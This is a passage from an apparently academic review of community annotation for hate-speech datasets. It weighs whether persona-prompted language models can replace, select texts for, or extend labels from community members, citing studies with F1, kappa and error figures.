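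For subjective tasks, they recommend reporting annotators' traits, such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. These examples omit race, sexuality, disability and dialect, so a paper could report all five traits without revealing whether any annotator belonged to the target group.

CrowdWorkSheets, a documentation framework by Díaz and colleagues, is a better starting point for community projects. Its questions cover whose perspectives a project favoured and how it found those people, whether the affected communities took part, what the annotators earned, and what risks they knew about in advance. Other questions cover how individual answers became final labels and whether people can withdraw their data later.

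The projects in this section suggest some additions:

- the exact wording of the question that established membership, and any test of dialect or experience
- the number of people who signed up, started and finished
- who chose the texts and wrote the definitions, and what the annotators changed
- pay per hour, including training, and whether people who stopped early received any

Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that researchers should not respond to calls for more detail by collecting sensitive information they don't need. For example, a project on AAVE has to report whether its annotators speak the dialect, but may have no reason to ask about their sexuality.

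## Can language models stand in for community annotators?

On current evidence, language models can't replace community members, but they may help a project make better use of the labels that members supply. Replacing members is attractive because they are hard to recruit and may find the work distressing. One way to attempt this is persona prompting, in which a researcher tells a model to answer as a member of a group, then uses its answer as that group's label.

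### From a persona to a decision

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tried a simple and a detailed way of prompting a model to label text as a member of a group. The simple prompt gave the model an identity, such as Black or White, and asked whether a text contained hate speech. For the detailed prompt, a program looked up keywords from the text on Wikipedia and used the results to invent an annotator with a biography and beliefs.

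One text argued that people born outside the United States should not be allowed to live there. For this text, the program generated a persona, Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small rural town who favours stricter border controls. No real Catholic helped write her biography, which largely determines how she will judge the text.

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, use a persona only for doubtful texts. Their system works as follows:

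1. A program identifies the group that the text may target.
2. A "moderator", which is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model with moderation instructions, judges whether the text is hate speech and gives its reasons.
3. If the moderator is confident, its label is final. If it is unsure, the program retrieves Wikipedia pages about the group, using five search queries.
4. A "community agent", which is the same model with a persona built from those pages, gives its own score and reasons.
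5. The moderator combines the two opinions into a final label.

For a text expressing a wish for America to return to how things were in the South, the encyclopedia pages would cover slavery and segregation. The agent's information about the community comes from the encyclopedia and from what Gemini learned in training.

### Whose labels did the personas match?

Both studies scored their personas against the existing crowdworker labels in ToxiGen, the largely machine-written collection, and neither compared them with real members of the groups.

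The 2025 study used 1,200 texts, about 200 for each of six groups. The table shows F1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The outgroup personas were White, Catholic, straight or male, depending on the target.

| Target group | No persona | Simple, ingroup | Simple, outgroup | Detailed, ingroup | Detailed, outgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Mexican | 0.639 | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
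| Muslim | 0.715 | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Jewish | 0.656 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.602 |
| LGBTQ | 0.669 | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.781 | 0.727 |
| Women | 0.756 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.822 | 0.731 |

Gajewska and colleagues emphasise that the simple ingroup persona beat the outgroup persona for every group. But the model did better still with no persona. Telling Gemini that it was Black raised the share of anti-Black hate speech it missed from 33% to 42%.

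The detailed ingroup persona beat the plain prompt for four of the six groups. However, it added background information from Wikipedia as well as an identity, and the White persona did better than the Black and Mexican personas on texts about those groups. The background may therefore have helped more than the identity. A prompt with the same background and no persona would have tested this.

The 2026 system did better than ordinary prompts on 600 ToxiGen texts, 100 for each of six groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns.

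| Method | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42.2% | 97.7% | 0.70 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 51.3% | 96.5% | 0.74 |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 95.5% | 0.77 |
| Moderator with community agents | 75.0% | 96.9% | 0.86 |
| Moderator alone | 35.2% | 100% | 0.68 |

Comparing the last two rows exaggerates what the community agents add. Without these agents, the moderator caught none of the hateful texts about LGBTQ people, whereas a plain prompt caught 43%. The moderator may have held off labelling texts as hateful because its instructions let it request help. The gain over step-by-step reasoning, from 0.77 to 0.86, is a fairer measure. Again, nobody tested an agent with the same Wikipedia pages but no community identity.

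These results show that extra context can help a model match crowdworkers' labels, but not that the model matches the community's labels. A model with a perfect score would reproduce any mistakes the crowdworkers made. A better test would take little extra work, because *ModelCitizens* already has ingroup labels for 2,520 ToxiGen statements, including statements about every group in both studies.

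### Tests against real annotators

Studies that compare personas with real people have had much weaker results. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, gave 17 models profiles that included gender, race, age, education and politics. The profiles changed over 80% of a model's answers in the most extreme case, but no text's label changed in every model. When the researchers gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the profiles of real annotators, its accuracy in predicting those annotators' toxicity labels rose only from 43% to 44%.

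Hu and Collier, who found that annotators' known characteristics account for little of the variation in their labels, also tested persona prompts. Adding profiles to the prompt lowered GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators on two toxicity datasets, from a kappa of 0.42 to 0.40 and from 0.24 to 0.20. The method worked better on survey questions whose answers depend strongly on background, where a large model captured up to 81% of the variation that a regression fitted to the real answers could explain.

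A persona could still be useful if it predicted a group's average well. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 openly available models and ratings from POPQUORN, the dataset whose annotators matched the US population. They compared the spread of each model's answers with the real group's, using a score that is 1 when the two match perfectly and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

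Telling chat-style models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators' offensiveness ratings by 0.074. The next table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the average across all annotators, and how far these models' ratings moved when they were told to answer as a member of that group. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
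|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models' ratings exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators and showed a difference for women that did not exist among the human annotators. Giving the models a Black annotator's profile moved their ratings in the right direction but made them match Black annotators' ratings less closely, probably because the models already rated many comments too high. The match did not get worse in versions of the same models without the final training that turns them into assistants, so that training may be a cause.

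The evidence is limited because most POPQUORN comments are not about the annotators' own groups, and each comment has about eight ratings, so often at most one could be from a Black annotator. The largest model tested also had 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, report more favourable results for toxicity. Adding one to three details about the annotator to the prompt improved agreement for four of five small models. The largest gain was for Mistral, whose kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and politics. But eight attributes can form 255 combinations, some of which would probably beat the plain prompt by luck, and the paper reports the best.

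Personas can also make members of a group seem more alike than they are, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025. One comment in POPQUORN attacked male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale, and one chose "very offensive". A Llama model prompted with a woman's profile gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost none. Running that prompt a hundred times would reproduce little of the women's disagreement.

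### Asking what a group would say

The best evidence for simulation comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026). In *From Fallback to Frontline*, they asked a model what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, rather than asking it to pretend to be a woman, and compared its estimate with real women's answers. They did the same for men and non-binary people. Each of the 120 comments had labels from about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people.

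A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women. Most projects collect no more community labels than that per text, but panels that small give only a rough estimate of a community's opinion.

Amin and colleagues explain the result by splitting the expected squared error of k averaged answers into parts:

error = bias² + c × V + (1 − c) × V / k

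V is the variance of a single answer, and c is the correlation between different answers' errors. Randomly chosen members who report their own views are an unbiased sample with uncorrelated errors, so their error is V / k, which shrinks as the number of people, k, grows. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its V is tiny, but repeating the question does not reduce its bias. The model can therefore have a smaller error than one or two members but a larger error than twenty.

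An estimate can also be accurate on average without reflecting anything specific to the group, so the researchers measured how well estimates tracked the differences between two groups from comment to comment. For differences between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people estimated their own group's view. It was below 0.08 for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.1 with less reasoning did about as well as people. For differences between women and men, the best models matched human estimators.

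More reasoning sometimes made predictions less accurate because models began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting opinions. Given a comment that included "MEN ARE TRASH", one model reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% would find it toxic, when 89% actually did.

The most recent models in this study were versions of GPT-5.4, and developers have since released stronger ones. These may estimate group opinion better, but they still need checking against group members' labels, especially for dialect and reclaimed slurs, which this study did not target.

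### What would justify replacing members?

A project that wants to replace member annotators with a language model needs to compare the model with a separate panel of members, on the kinds of text it will label. The project should report results separately for texts on which members and outsiders disagree, since a model could do well overall by copying the majority.

When community members disagree, a model that matches a typical member may still be a poor substitute for them. In the study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues, Black annotators wanted to report 24% of n-word posts by Black authors, and pairs of annotators agreed about 70% of the time. A program that never reported anything would match 76% of their answers, which is more than the annotators matched each other. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for replacing annotators, includes simulations of this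 problem, in which human agreement is very low and the model ignores the texts.

Researchers also need to decide whether a model's label should change with the persona in the prompt. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) counts it as bias if the label changes when the prompt calls the annotator male instead of female. That makes sense when the model is applying a written policy. When it is standing in for people in a survey of opinion, its labels should change with gender, but only where real men and women differ.

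### Choosing texts for members to read

A model that only chooses which texts members label can be less accurate than one that replaces them, because members still supply the labels. Suppose a collection of 10,000 posts has 500 labels that members would correct. If members read 500 posts chosen at random, they will find about 25 of these errors. If a model picks 500 posts that include 150 of the errors, they will find six times as many.

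The community-agent system suggests one way to do this. Its moderator marks doubtful texts, which a project could send to real community members. The moderator alone caught none of the hateful texts about LGBTQ people, while the full system caught 77%. If the moderator behaved the same way in both tests, it must have marked at least 77% of those hateful texts as doubtful. The paper doesn't report how many harmless texts it marked, so we don't know how much members would have to read.

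To justify this use, a project should show that the model finds more disputed posts than random selection does. The project also needs a random sample, because the model will not select coded insults that it confidently classifies as harmless. The selected posts also can't be used to estimate how often the labels are wrong, since their error rate in the example is 30%, compared with 5% in the whole collection. Selection may also expose members to a higher concentration of abuse, so the daily limit should be lower.

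### Extending a small set of labels

A model can also label a large collection while members label a small random sample of it. Comparing their labels on that sample shows the model's average error. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as harmful. In a random sample of 200 posts from the collection, the model labels 32% as harmful and members label 20%. The model's figure is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 18%.

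The benefit of the correction depends on how often the model and the members disagree. An estimate from the 200 human labels alone would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the model disagrees with members on 14% of posts, the correction reduces this to about 2.5, as if members had labelled around 45 more posts. If it disagrees on 30%, the standard error rises to 3.8, and the project would do better to ignore the model. More advanced versions of the correction give an unhelpful model less weight.

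*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested such corrections on 1,000 ratings from POPQUORN, with 200 of them as the human sample. GPT-5.2's estimates of different age groups' average offensiveness ratings were off by 19.7 percentage points when it was given persona prompts. Correcting the model with a random sample of human ratings reduced this error to 3.9 points. The main results don't include an estimate from the 200 human ratings alone, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

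Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more ratings from groups for which the model seemed least accurate. This slightly improved the estimate for people over 50, but Black annotators supplied only 6.8 of the 200 offensiveness ratings on average, compared with 9.0 under random sampling. A community project should therefore set a minimum number of labels from the group it focuses on.

These corrections produce averages for a whole collection of posts. They don't provide reference labels that show whether members would consider a particular post harmful.

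### Accuracy and the right to a say

The argument from stake would still hold even if a model could simulate members' answers perfectly. Predicting their answers doesn't give them any power over the decision, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't give voters the power they have in an election.

Community members can also reject the question they are asked, as the Uli activists and the Kenyan fact-checkers did when they got the labels changed. A model might suggest similar changes if asked, but it can't consent to them on a community's behalf or hold a company to a promise.

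Gajewska and colleagues write that their community agents put "participatory involvement" into practice, although no members of the six communities took part. Developers who use such a system should call its output simulated labels, so that nobody mistakes it for the community's agreement.
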